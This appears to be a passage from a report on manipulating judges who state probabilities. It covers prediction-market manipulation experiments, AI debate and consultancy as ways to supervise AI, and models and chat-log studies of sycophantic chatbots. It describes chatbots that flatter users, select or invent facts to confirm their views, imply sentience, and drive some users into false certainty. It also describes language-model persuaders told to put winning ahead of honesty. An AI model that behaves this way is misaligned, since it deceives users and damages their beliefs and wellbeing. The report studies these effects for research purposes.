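In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009), Hanson and Ryan Oprea reach a more optimistic conclusion for a different kind of market, in which a dealer sets the price after seeing the total of all orders but not who placed them. The manipulator wants the price to be close to some target. The other traders know the target's average value and how much it varies, but not its value on this occasion. They can allow for the average, so it has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part causes pricing errors that informed traders can profit from, which gives more people a reason to pay for information. As a result, the price can be more accurate on average than it would be without a manipulator.

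Huang and Shoham object that the result requires traders to know the average target and its variance, and that it concerns average accuracy and doesn't apply to market scoring rules. An example with a known manipulator in a log-rule market shows why it may not carry over. Suppose everyone believes 0.5, b is $100, and a trader could pay for a test that would change their belief to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. At a price of 0.5, the test is worth $8.23. If a known manipulator has moved the price to 0.7, a trader who takes the test expects to make $16.95 before the cost of the test, while one who just moves the price back to 0.5 expects to make $8.72. The test still adds $8.23, so the manipulator has given traders a reason to correct the price but no extra reason to pay for the test.

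Hanson, Oprea and David Porter also ran a laboratory market in which half the participants earned more if prices were high. The others knew that manipulators were present but not who they were. According to Chen and colleagues, the manipulators tried to raise prices, but the others were willing to trade at lower prices, and the market stayed as accurate as before. This agrees with the theory that traders who expect a bias can offset it. However, the manipulators' bonus depended on prices throughout the session, not just the final price.

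### Random bets on 817 markets

Traders outside the laboratory may not expect a manipulator at all. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this situation on Manifold, a site where traders bet with a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations at the time. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bet "yes" in each market in one group until its price rose by 5 percentage points, bet "no" in each market in another until its price fell by 5, and left the third group alone. They placed the bets between December 2023 and April 2024, and recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

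The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the "yes" and "no" groups.

| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The last figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points. It also includes 46 markets whose questions had been settled by then. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points.

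The bets carried no information, so traders who recognized them as random would have completely reversed their effect on the price. The result looks more like Huang and Shoham's unsuspected manipulator, whose trades other people take for evidence. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, the price fails to recover fully even when traders keep their original beliefs, because they are risk-averse and have limited money. With 11 traders whose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a move from 0.50 to 0.55 reverses by only about 40%. The move reverses by less if traders adjust their beliefs towards the price, and not at all if they adopt the price as their belief.

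The differences between markets fit this model reasonably well. After a week, the gap had closed by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17% in markets with fewer. It had closed by 47% when the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, which gave traders another estimate to consult, and by 23% otherwise. Both differences are significant only at the 10% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also didn't assign these features at random, so busy markets may differ in other ways.

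These markets also offered little reward for correcting the price. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market in which a 5-point move would have cost more than $2 (200 units of the currency). In a market at this limit, a trader who knew that the right price was 0.50 would earn only about 10 cents on average by moving it back from 0.55. Average trading volume over the day before the bets was about 25 cents. The price changes may therefore have persisted partly because few traders were interested, and the experiment can't separate this from traders learning from a false signal.

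In a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again partly reverted, but over the following week they remained higher on average in the "yes" markets than in the "no" markets. Both experiments used small moves that left the price looking plausible. A larger move might have attracted more attention and been less persuasive.

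The experiment can't test the price-reach formula, because Manifold sets prices from the market's reserves of "yes" and "no" shares instead of using the log rule. In a market that opened at 0.5, spending B on "yes" shares multiplies the odds by (1 + B/n)², where n is the number of "no" shares in reserve before the purchase. As under the log rule, the price approaches 1 without reaching it, but a large budget moves it less.

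In an earlier racetrack experiment, by contrast, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses and then cancelled them, and the bets' effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that people who bet on races every week may agree more closely on the right odds, which makes a false signal less convincing.

### Traders with a large share of the money

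In 2024, a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump through the prediction market Polymarket and temporarily raised Trump's odds. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation to study how much money such a trader, known as a *whale*, needs to do this. Each simulated market had one whale, who always valued the contract at 0.1 above the expected true probability, and 100 other traders, who received new, slightly noisy information about the truth in every round. The price rose when there were more buy orders than sell orders and fell when there were fewer.

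They also derive a formula for where the price settles. If traders order in proportion to their money and to the difference between their belief and the price, buying and selling balance at

price = (1 − ρ) × true probability + ρ × the whale's valuation,

where ρ is the whale's share of all the money. The error is therefore ρ times the whale's overvaluation, and simulations with a whale who held half the money agreed with this.

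Smart and colleagues conclude that the whale needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error. With 100 other traders, that is 67 times the average trader's budget. But if the whale overvalues the contract by 0.1, 40% of the money produces an error of just 0.04. A manipulator who wanted the highest possible price would trade as if the event were certain. If the true probability were 0.5, the formula gives the same error with only 8% of the money. The 8% figure is rough because the formula uses an approximation that works best when valuations are close to the price.

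How far the whale can move the price depends on how much money other traders have, whereas under Hanson's rule it depends first on the liquidity parameter b, which the operator sets, and then on how later traders respond. In both approaches, a manipulator's losses go to better-informed traders. In the simulations, those traders made considerable profits while the whale distorted the price.

The simulated markets recovered more readily than the ones on Manifold. Errors faded at about the same rate when traders gave the market price some weight in forming their beliefs, unless that weight was large. At full weight, the price recovered slowly and sometimes overshot. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, even moderate learning from the price makes a false move last longer. Their traders rely only on their original beliefs and the price, while the simulated traders receive new information about the truth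 in every round. Many real questions go weeks without news, and a false price is likely to last longer in those markets.

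## Debates and one-sided advice before judges who state probabilities

False prices tend to last when few traders have a reason to correct them. In a *debate*, somebody always has a reason to correct the judge, because two persuaders argue for opposite answers and each wants the judge to give their own answer a higher probability. In a *consultancy*, a single persuader argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong. Researchers usually assign the wrong answer half the time, so the judge can't infer the right answer from the side the consultant argues.

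Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, and the judge can find the right answer without being an expert.

### What a second persuader adds

In the earlier example, a company ran 20 trials of a treatment and showed a naive judge only five successes, which moved the judge from 0.5 to 0.88. If a rival replies with five failures from the same 20 trials, the judge returns to 0.5. Each failure is 1.5 times as likely with a poor treatment as with a good one, so five failures exactly cancel five successes. The judge's expected Brier loss falls from about 0.39 to about 0.25.

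This judge is no longer misled but has learned almost nothing, because either side could find five favourable results whether the treatment was good or poor. To learn more, the judge needs something that only one side could produce. For example, the rival might show that the company had hidden 15 results and challenge it to publish them.

### A log score with a charge for each round

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. The persuaders had the whole story, which averaged 27,700 characters. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. Consultants had twice both limits. In either format, the persuaders could therefore quote at most 1.8% of an average story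 per round.

The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round, then decided whether to stop. The final score was

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05t,

where t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who reports 0.5 without hearing anything scores −1. The charge doesn't depend on the reported probability, so the rule is still strictly proper. Each debater's score was the base-two logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer, with no charge for length.

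Given the charge, another round is worth hearing only if the judge expects to gain more than 0.05 bits from it. A judge at 0.5 should continue if the next round is likely to move the probability by more than about 13 points either way. At 0.9, about 7.5 points is enough, because the log score rewards small improvements more when the judge is nearly certain.

Michael and colleagues used a proper scoring rule to rank judges on a leaderboard, but not to set anyone's pay. They paid judges by the hour, asked them to maximize their average score, and showed them on screen the score they would get for each possible outcome. These incentives are weaker than payment by score, and slightly different. A judge who cares only about coming first may gamble on extreme reports to overtake a rival, although averaging over many sessions makes this less attractive.

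### Many right answers, poor scores

The 19 participants, all employees of New York University, served as both persuaders and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, replaced the human persuaders in some sessions.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
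| Right answers | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

*Calibration error* is the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right. The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues added the consultancies partway through the project, so the two formats had a somewhat different mix of judges. The difference in accuracy remained significant when they accounted for this.

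The judges picked the right answer fairly often but were too confident when they were wrong, which lowered their scores. In three of the four formats, they would have scored higher by reporting 0.5 at the start and stopping there. The length penalty explains part of this, but without it the average score in human consultancy would still have been only about −1.0, which is what a judge gets by reporting 0.5. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always gave the chosen answer a probability of 0.74 would have scored −0.83 before the penalty.

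Debate judges scored better, at about −0.8 before the charge, but they too were overconfident near certainty. When they gave an answer a probability of at least 95%, it was right 88% of the time. A judge who reports 99% in such cases averages −0.81, while one who reports 88% averages −0.53.

### How a judge reached 99% on the wrong answer

In one debate, the persuader defending the correct answer lied about who had killed a character. The opponent challenged the claim, and the judge noticed that nothing in the quotations supported it. Over the debate, the judge's probability for the wrong answer went from 0.5 to 0.65, down to 0.25, up to 0.67 and finally to 0.99. The final report had a log loss of 6.64 bits. A correct report of 0.99 scores just under one bit better than a report of 0.5, so the judge would need nearly six of them to make up for this error.

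The judge was right to distrust the debater but changed their probability too much. A lie is strong evidence against an answer only if people defending correct answers rarely lie. Irving, Christiano and Amodei wanted judges to rule automatically against anyone they caught lying, because they thought a skilled debater defending the truth would never need to lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because human debaters misread stories and make tactical mistakes.

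They also classified the causes of the wrong verdicts in each human format, which had about two dozen wrong verdicts each. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument. In a third, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could reply. The most common problem in consultancy, at 52% of wrong verdicts, was that the judge couldn't get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence that an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

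### Judges who already have an opinion

Almost all the judges in this experiment began near 0.5 because they knew nothing about the stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people had firm views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges assessed 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

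GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, played every persuader. It could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side, and its instructions put winning ahead of honesty. Judges answered "true" or "false" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then heard three rounds of argument and answered again. The study had 448 sessions of each format.

| | Right answers before | Right answers after | Brier loss before | Brier loss after |
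|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

A judge with no opinion, who always reports 0.5, has a Brier loss of 0.25. The judges' loss started slightly above this. Debate brought it slightly below 0.25, while consultancy made it much higher.

Rahman and colleagues calculated the Brier scores afterwards and describe no payment that depended on them. The judges also rated their confidence, which is not quite the same as stating a probability. Someone who answers "true" with a confidence of 30 probably doesn't mean that the claim is 70% likely to be false, but the rating is scored as if they did, so the comparison with 0.25 is rough. The changes within each format are more reliable because the judges used the same scale before and after.

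The comparison between formats has another weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Practice and selection may account for some of debate's advantage, but they can't explain why the same judges' reports got worse during a consultancy.

Consultancy did most of its damage to people with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 56%. When the consultant argued against a correct first answer, 61% of the mainstream group abandoned it, compared with 39% of the sceptics. The sceptics' accuracy rose from 59% to 64% after consultancy, and debate's advantage of about 5 points for this group was not statistically significant.

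### How much should a judge trust the feeling of being convinced?

An aware judge's expected score can't fall, because the judge can always ignore the consultant. The judges in the COVID-19 study could have done this by repeating their first answer and rating. Instead, their average loss rose by 0.069, so they must have misjudged either the consultant's motives or the strength of the evidence.

One way to see the mistake is to treat being convinced as evidence and calculate its likelihood ratio from the published accuracy figures.

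| Consultant | Convinces the judge when right | Convinces the judge when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Justified belief, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, unread stories | 74% | 13% | 5.7 | 0.85 |
| Human, unread stories | about 88% | 40% | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, opposing the judge's first answer on COVID-19 | 75% | 51% | 1.5 | 0.60 |

Human consultants were more persuasive than GPT-4 whichever answer they defended, and the gap was larger when they were wrong. A judge who finds a human consultant convincing should therefore assign a probability of only about 0.69 to the consultant's answer. An unconvinced judge has stronger evidence and should assign 0.83 to the other answer. A judge who followed these two rules would score about −0.81 before the length penalty, compared with roughly −1.0 for the actual judges, without being any better at spotting bad arguments.

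The last row looks worse once we account for the judges' first answers, which were right 63% of the time in these sessions. A consultant who disagreed was therefore more likely to be wrong than right, and a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the probability that the consultant is right from 0.37 to only 0.47. The outcomes match this estimate: of the 133 judges who switched to the consultant's answer, 71 were wrong to do so. Agreement was even less informative. Judges stayed with an agreeing consultant 90% of the time when the consultant was right and 81% when the consultant was wrong, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

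These are averages, and a judge who can tell strong arguments from weak ones should do better. But they show how far an aware judge might discount a skilled persuader's advice, and that a more skilled persuader doesn't always shift such a judge further. If the extra skill mainly makes wrong answers more convincing, the likelihood ratio falls towards one and honest consultants have less influence.

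It is harder to say which mistake the judges made. In the story experiment, people took turns as judge and persuader, so the judges knew that consultants often had to defend wrong answers. They must therefore have overrated the evidence itself. In the COVID-19 experiment, some judges may also have mistaken the consultant for an impartial fact-checker, and the results can't separate the two explanations.

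### Human judges and weaker AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of these experiments. Its review of the field describes mixed results. Debates between strong language models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and one study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

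Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known science and technology, including supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". They arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after the debate. Each of the 507 participants in the human experiments judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

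Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Judges who started out less confident gained more from debate. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

They also asked some participants about a different claim on the same topic, to test whether debate had corrected the broader belief. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and the paper concludes that the benefit transferred, but the reported p-value of 1.0 gives no statistical support for that conclusion.

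Results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Both models already knew most of the answers, so debate had much less room to help them than it had with people who began below 50%. The comparison is therefore limited evidence about humans and AI systems in general, though a real fall in accuracy would still be a sign of poor judgment.

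The COVID-19 study had more encouraging results for AI judges. GPT-4o judges were right 69.8% of the time after debate, about the same as people. Giving each judge the background and beliefs of a human participant raised accuracy to 78.5% when the debaters knew those details and 77.3% when they didn't.

### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

Experiments usually count a debater as dishonest if they defend the wrong answer. But a debater who believes a false claim isn't lying, and may defend it as well as an opponent who believes the truth. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether the debater's beliefs matter.

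The questions were moral dilemmas and contested opinions, which have no agreed right answer. To identify a model's belief, the researchers asked it each question five times, took the most common answer, then reworded the question to see whether the answer stayed the same. Of 300 questions, 145 produced consistent answers from all four models. The models then debated these questions before a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose the winner.

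Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This supports the idea behind debate, since it suggests that insincere arguments are harder to make convincing. However, another model that compared pairs of arguments by the same debater rated the insincere ones higher, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards polish may therefore favour the argument the debater doesn't believe.

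These results concern AI judges, and without right answers they can't show whether anyone's probabilities became more accurate. If the pattern holds more widely, a judge who finds a debater convincing has learned something about what the debater believes, which is evidence about the world only to the extent that the debater's beliefs tend to be true.

In another test, the models read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them, then chose which side to defend. They tended to choose the judge's side over their own. A judge should therefore be wary of treating an adviser's choice of side as evidence, particularly if the adviser knows what the judge thinks.

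The judge also favoured the debater who spoke second when that debater could read the other's latest argument before replying. If speaking order is unrelated to the truth, a judge aware of this advantage would correct for it. The 2026 experiment avoided the problem by having both debaters write at the same time.

### Would paying for accuracy help?

Neither Michael and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues varied what judges earned for accuracy, so their experiments can't show whether payment makes judges harder to mislead. In the urn experiment by Farina and colleagues, judges paid by a proper scoring rule still gave too much weight to selected evidence. Payment may reduce such errors, but it doesn't eliminate them.

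Michael and colleagues suggest stronger incentives to keep judges from stopping too early. The judges were paid by the hour, so a longer debate cost them no money, yet many stopped when another round would probably have improved their scores. The researchers hadn't allowed for the effort of judging another round, which they think may have put judges off. Higher stakes would help to outweigh that effort.

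With more effort, a judge can even overcome a dishonest consultant. In one session, the consultant defended the wrong answer to a question about why people in a story agree to have their bodies altered. After five rounds, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.25. The judge then asked for the exact passages that the consultant had been skipping, and one of them showed that hardly anyone wanted the procedure. After nine rounds, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9. The judge scored about −0.6 including the penalty for length, but would have scored below −2 by stopping after the fifth round.

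Michael and colleagues describe this success as unusual. Judges in human consultancies already asked for more rounds than debate judges and saw more of the story (5.8% compared with 3.5%), but still did worse. Higher stakes would encourage a judge to keep asking questions, but a consultant who knows the story can keep evading them.

To measure the effect of payment, researchers could give judges the same consultants and randomly assign some to a flat wage and others to low or high stakes under a proper scoring rule. They would also need to record how long each judge spent and what questions they asked. If judges with more at stake scored higher only because they asked more questions, fixing the number of rounds should remove most of the benefit. If they also became less confident after hearing the same arguments, payment would also be changing how they weighed the evidence.

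## A flattering chatbot and a user who updates correctly

A conversation with a chatbot can run to hundreds of messages, and a judge who trusts the chatbot may count each one as new evidence. Suppose the judge gives a claim a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. The chatbot then sends ten messages supporting the claim, and the judge doubles the odds after each one. This multiplies the odds by 1,024, to about 114 to 1, and raises the probability to about 0.99.

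An aware judge's belief can move only a limited amount on average, however many messages arrive, but this naive judge has no such limit because every message multiplies the odds by the same factor. A proper scoring rule then rewards the judge for reporting the updated belief. Under the Brier score, a judge whose belief has reached 0.99 expects a loss of less than 0.01 from reporting it and about 0.80 from going back to 0.1. If the messages were empty and the claim's true probability was still 0.1, reporting 0.99 has an average loss of 0.88, compared with 0.09 for the old report.

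### What suspicion is worth

A small doubt about the speaker, held from the start, puts a ceiling on all this. Let ε be the probability the judge gives to a speaker who would produce this same transcript whatever the truth. Otherwise the speaker is honest, and would produce it with probability a if the claim is true and b if it is false. Assuming that manipulative speakers are equally common for true and false claims, the likelihood ratio of the whole transcript is

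[(1 − ε)a + ε] / [(1 − ε)b + ε].

The top can't exceed 1, because a is a probability, and the bottom can't fall below ε. Therefore

rise in the odds ≤ 1/ε.

With a prior of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the odds can rise from 1:9 to at most 10:9, a belief of about 0.53. More messages of the same kind would not raise that limit. The judge's belief can rise from 0.1 to 0.99 only if the judge initially gave such a speaker a probability of less than about 1 in 900.

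The judge's belief will often stay far below the ceiling. Suppose an honest speaker's messages each support the claim with probability 2/3 if it is true and 1/3 if it is false, so that each supportive message from an honest speaker doubles the odds. Even for a true claim, an honest speaker would send ten supportive messages out of ten only 1.7% of the time, while a speaker who always agrees would do so every time. After ten out of ten, the judge with ε = 0.1 is 98% sure that the speaker always agrees, and believes the claim with a probability of only 0.11. A manipulator would do better to imitate an honest speaker with a true claim, who sends an unsupportive message about one time in three. If the judge suspects this kind of manipulator instead, ten supportive messages raise the belief to 0.52, close to the ceiling.

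The doubt has to be about the speaker, though. A judge who instead gives each message a separate 10% chance of being empty multiplies the odds by 1.75 every time and reaches a belief of 0.97 after ten messages. The doubt also has to cover the whole conversation. A judge who becomes suspicious at message fifty and discounts only later messages keeps the belief that the first fifty produced.

The ceiling rises when the manipulative speaker could have said many different things. If that speaker would produce this particular transcript with probability m, the limit becomes

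rise in the odds ≤ 1 + (1 − ε)a/(εm).

When a and m are equal, this is 1/ε again. But suppose a manipulator would choose at random among 100 stories, while an honest speaker with a true claim would certainly tell this one. With a 10% suspicion, the odds can then rise by a factor of up to 901, so the suspicion no longer keeps the judge below 0.99. The bound weakens when a manipulator was unlikely to choose the same content. Variety of wording alone doesn't weaken it, because an honest speaker also has countless ways of putting things, which shrinks a along with m. A judge who remembers what they just said can predict a flatterer's replies quite well, even though the replies may look varied across users.

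### A bot with no belief to promote

A chatbot can shift a judge's beliefs without being designed to promote any particular belief. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with or validate its user at the expense of accuracy, and training on users' approval encourages it. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether sycophancy could explain what journalists call "AI psychosis", in which people come to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases. In one, an accountant with no history of mental illness came to believe within weeks that he was living in a false universe.

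The model concerns a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the truth is that they are safe. The user starts at 0.5. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random according to their belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so seven times in ten.
2. The bot privately looks up two facts. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the falsehood with probability 2/5.
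3. With probability π, the bot replies sycophantically, making whichever claim about those facts most strengthens the opinion just voiced, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the facts at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

Each reply therefore multiplies the user's odds on the falsehood by either 3/2 or 2/3. A *delusional spiral* is a rising belief in the falsehood, and a *catastrophic* one reaches 99% within 100 rounds. Starting from even odds, reaching 99% takes twelve more replies favoring the falsehood than favoring the truth. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

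With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened. They were significantly more common at every positive value of π, even 0.1, and happened in half of the conversations at π = 1. The table gives the rates in between, calculated from the rules for conversations of unlimited length. Stopping at 100 rounds would lower these rates somewhat, mainly at low values of π, where beliefs drift slowly. The last column is for a bot restricted to true statements.

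| Sycophancy rate π | Belief in the falsehood beyond which replies tend to deepen it | Spirals, bot may invent facts | Spirals, bot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | none | 3% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 15% |

The second column, for a bot that may invent facts, shows how agreement alone produces extreme beliefs. When π = 0.5 and the user's belief in the falsehood is 0.5, 45% of replies support the falsehood, so the replies favour the truth overall. But the user may, by chance, get several misleading replies early on. If these raise the belief to 0.8, the user voices the falsehood four times in five, the bot validates it whenever it is being sycophantic, and 60% of replies support it. Those replies strengthen the belief, so the user voices it more often still. With the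 same bot and the same habits, a user who happened to hear facts favouring the truth first would have moved towards the truth instead.

A bot that invents facts does harm even without flattery. Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that, with probability π, made a random claim unrelated to the user's opinion. At π = 1, this bot would lead about 23% of users to 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. The sycophantic bot's rate is about twice as high because each error makes the next one more likely.

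To estimate π in real chatbots, the paper cites a benchmark study that found sycophancy in 50% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. That rate corresponds only loosely to π. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that models in the same benchmark abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

### Certainty without information

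Batista and Griffiths analyse a slightly different flattering chatbot, which draws its examples as if the user's stated hypothesis were true. They prove that if naive users state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, the average belief across all users stays the same, even though each user becomes increasingly certain of some hypothesis.

Like the prosecutor facing an aware judge, the flattering chatbot can't move the average report, but it has the opposite effect on accuracy. The prosecutor's evidence was real, so it reduced the expected Brier loss by the average squared shift. The chatbot's examples depend only on what the user said, so they increase the expected loss by the average squared shift. Suppose every user starts at 0.1, and that figure is right. After a long conversation, about 10% of users are sure that the claim is true and 90% are sure that it is false, so the average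 loss doubles from 0.09 to 0.18. The average report stays at the prior with both the prosecutor and the chatbot, so an observer would have to compare the reports with what actually happened to tell the cases apart.

### True statements can still mislead

In the second version of Chandra and colleagues' model, the bot can report only true facts. When it is being sycophantic, it chooses between two facts and reports one that contradicts the user's opinion only if both do. A user who voices the falsehood then hears support for it 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial bot. The bot is selecting evidence, like the company that showed only its successes, but the user's last remark determines which side it favors.

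Restricting the bot to true statements made spirals much rarer, though they still increased with π and remained significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1. In a long conversation with a fully sycophantic but truthful bot, about 15% of naive users end up sure of the falsehood and the rest sure of the truth. Their average Brier loss is therefore about 0.15, compared with 0.25 if they ignored the bot. With a bot that may invent facts, the average loss is already about 0.31 at π = 0.5, so users would do better to ignore it. The log score penalizes listening to the truthful bot more heavily, because the misled minority grow ever more certain and their losses grow without limit.

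The user could also break the loop by tossing a coin before each message to decide which opinion to voice. A fully sycophantic, truthful bot would then support the truth 84% of the time after one opinion and 36% after the other, which averages to the 60% that the naive user assumes. The spiral rate would fall back to 0.8%. Tossing a coin would not protect the user from a bot that invents facts, since its replies may contain no information about the truth, but it would stop the user's own errors from feeding back into those replies.

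Batista and Griffiths tested how people respond to evidence that is true but selected. They gave 557 online participants a number puzzle in which the sequence 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. In every condition where the researchers specified the sequences, all of them fit the true rule.

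| Instructions to the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Give random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot produced much the same results as the one instructed to confirm. Random sequences, chosen without regard to the participant's beliefs, led to five times as many discoveries. In a fifth condition, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about the sequences, and the discovery rate was 11.8%.

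The evidence is stronger on confidence than on discovery, where the difference between confirming and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant. In the random condition, 16% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming one, so those who stayed may have differed from those who left. Everyone who finished earned $1.10, regardless of accuracy. A participant paid by a proper scoring rule might have tried harder to disprove their own guess, but a chatbot that confirmed the guess would still have shown them the same sequences.

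### How ideal is the ideal user?

The user in these simulations applies Bayes' rule perfectly but starts out certain that the bot is impartial. Because no transcript can change a belief held with probability 1, the user would still think the bot impartial after a hundred replies that agreed with whatever they had last said. In this report's terms, the user is a naive judge, and is "ideal" only in applying Bayes' rule correctly.

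Chandra and colleagues therefore also modelled an *informed* user, who knows exactly how the bot works but not the value of π. This user starts by treating all values of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then learns about π and the question together. On average, informed users learned how sycophantic their bot was. Their beliefs about the question stayed near 0.5 when the bot was highly sycophantic and moved towards the truth when it was mostly honest.

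Informed users spiralled much less often than naive users at every level of sycophancy, but some still did. When the bot could invent facts, the rate of spirals was significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, and it declined from 0.6 upwards because constant agreement revealed the bot's sycophancy. When the bot could report only true facts, the rate kept rising with π and was above the baseline from 0.2. The truthful bot was therefore more dangerous to informed users. Chandra and colleagues suspect that its flattery is harder to detect. This fits the bot's rules, under which it contradicts a user who voices the falsehood 36% of the time even at π = 1.

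They compare this result to the prosecutor's success with an aware judge. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that the effect must be small. By the limit that protected innocent defendants, the odds of a false claim can rise by a factor of 99 in at most 1 case in 99, even if the judge checks the odds after every message. So if bots really were spread evenly over all values of π, as the informed user assumes, at most about 1% of informed users could ever reach 99% confidence in the falsehood. The share can exceed that figure for some values of π only if it falls below it for others. The prosecutor could succeed much more often because the court needed a belief of only 0.5.

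This guarantee doesn't hold for a user with the wrong expectations about bots, and real users can't reliably know how common flattery is. Chandra and colleagues also argue that a tiny increase matters when a billion people use chatbots, since 0.1% of them is a million people.

The paper's claim that real people could resist no better than the ideal user is harder to accept. Someone who ignored the chatbot, or was too stubborn to move twelve steps, would never spiral in this model. Real users can also ask a friend or look something up, while the modelled user hears only from the bot. On the other hand, real users may want to believe what the bot tells them. According to the paper, the accountant and another user who spiralled both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery, and carried on. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*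 fairly objects that the model reduces complex beliefs to a binary question, and that nobody knows how often such spirals happen to real people. The simulations show that agreement can produce false certainty even in a user who updates correctly.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected real chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 categories of behaviour and had one of Google's Gemini models label every message.

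Most of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, though the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they implied that they were sentient. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

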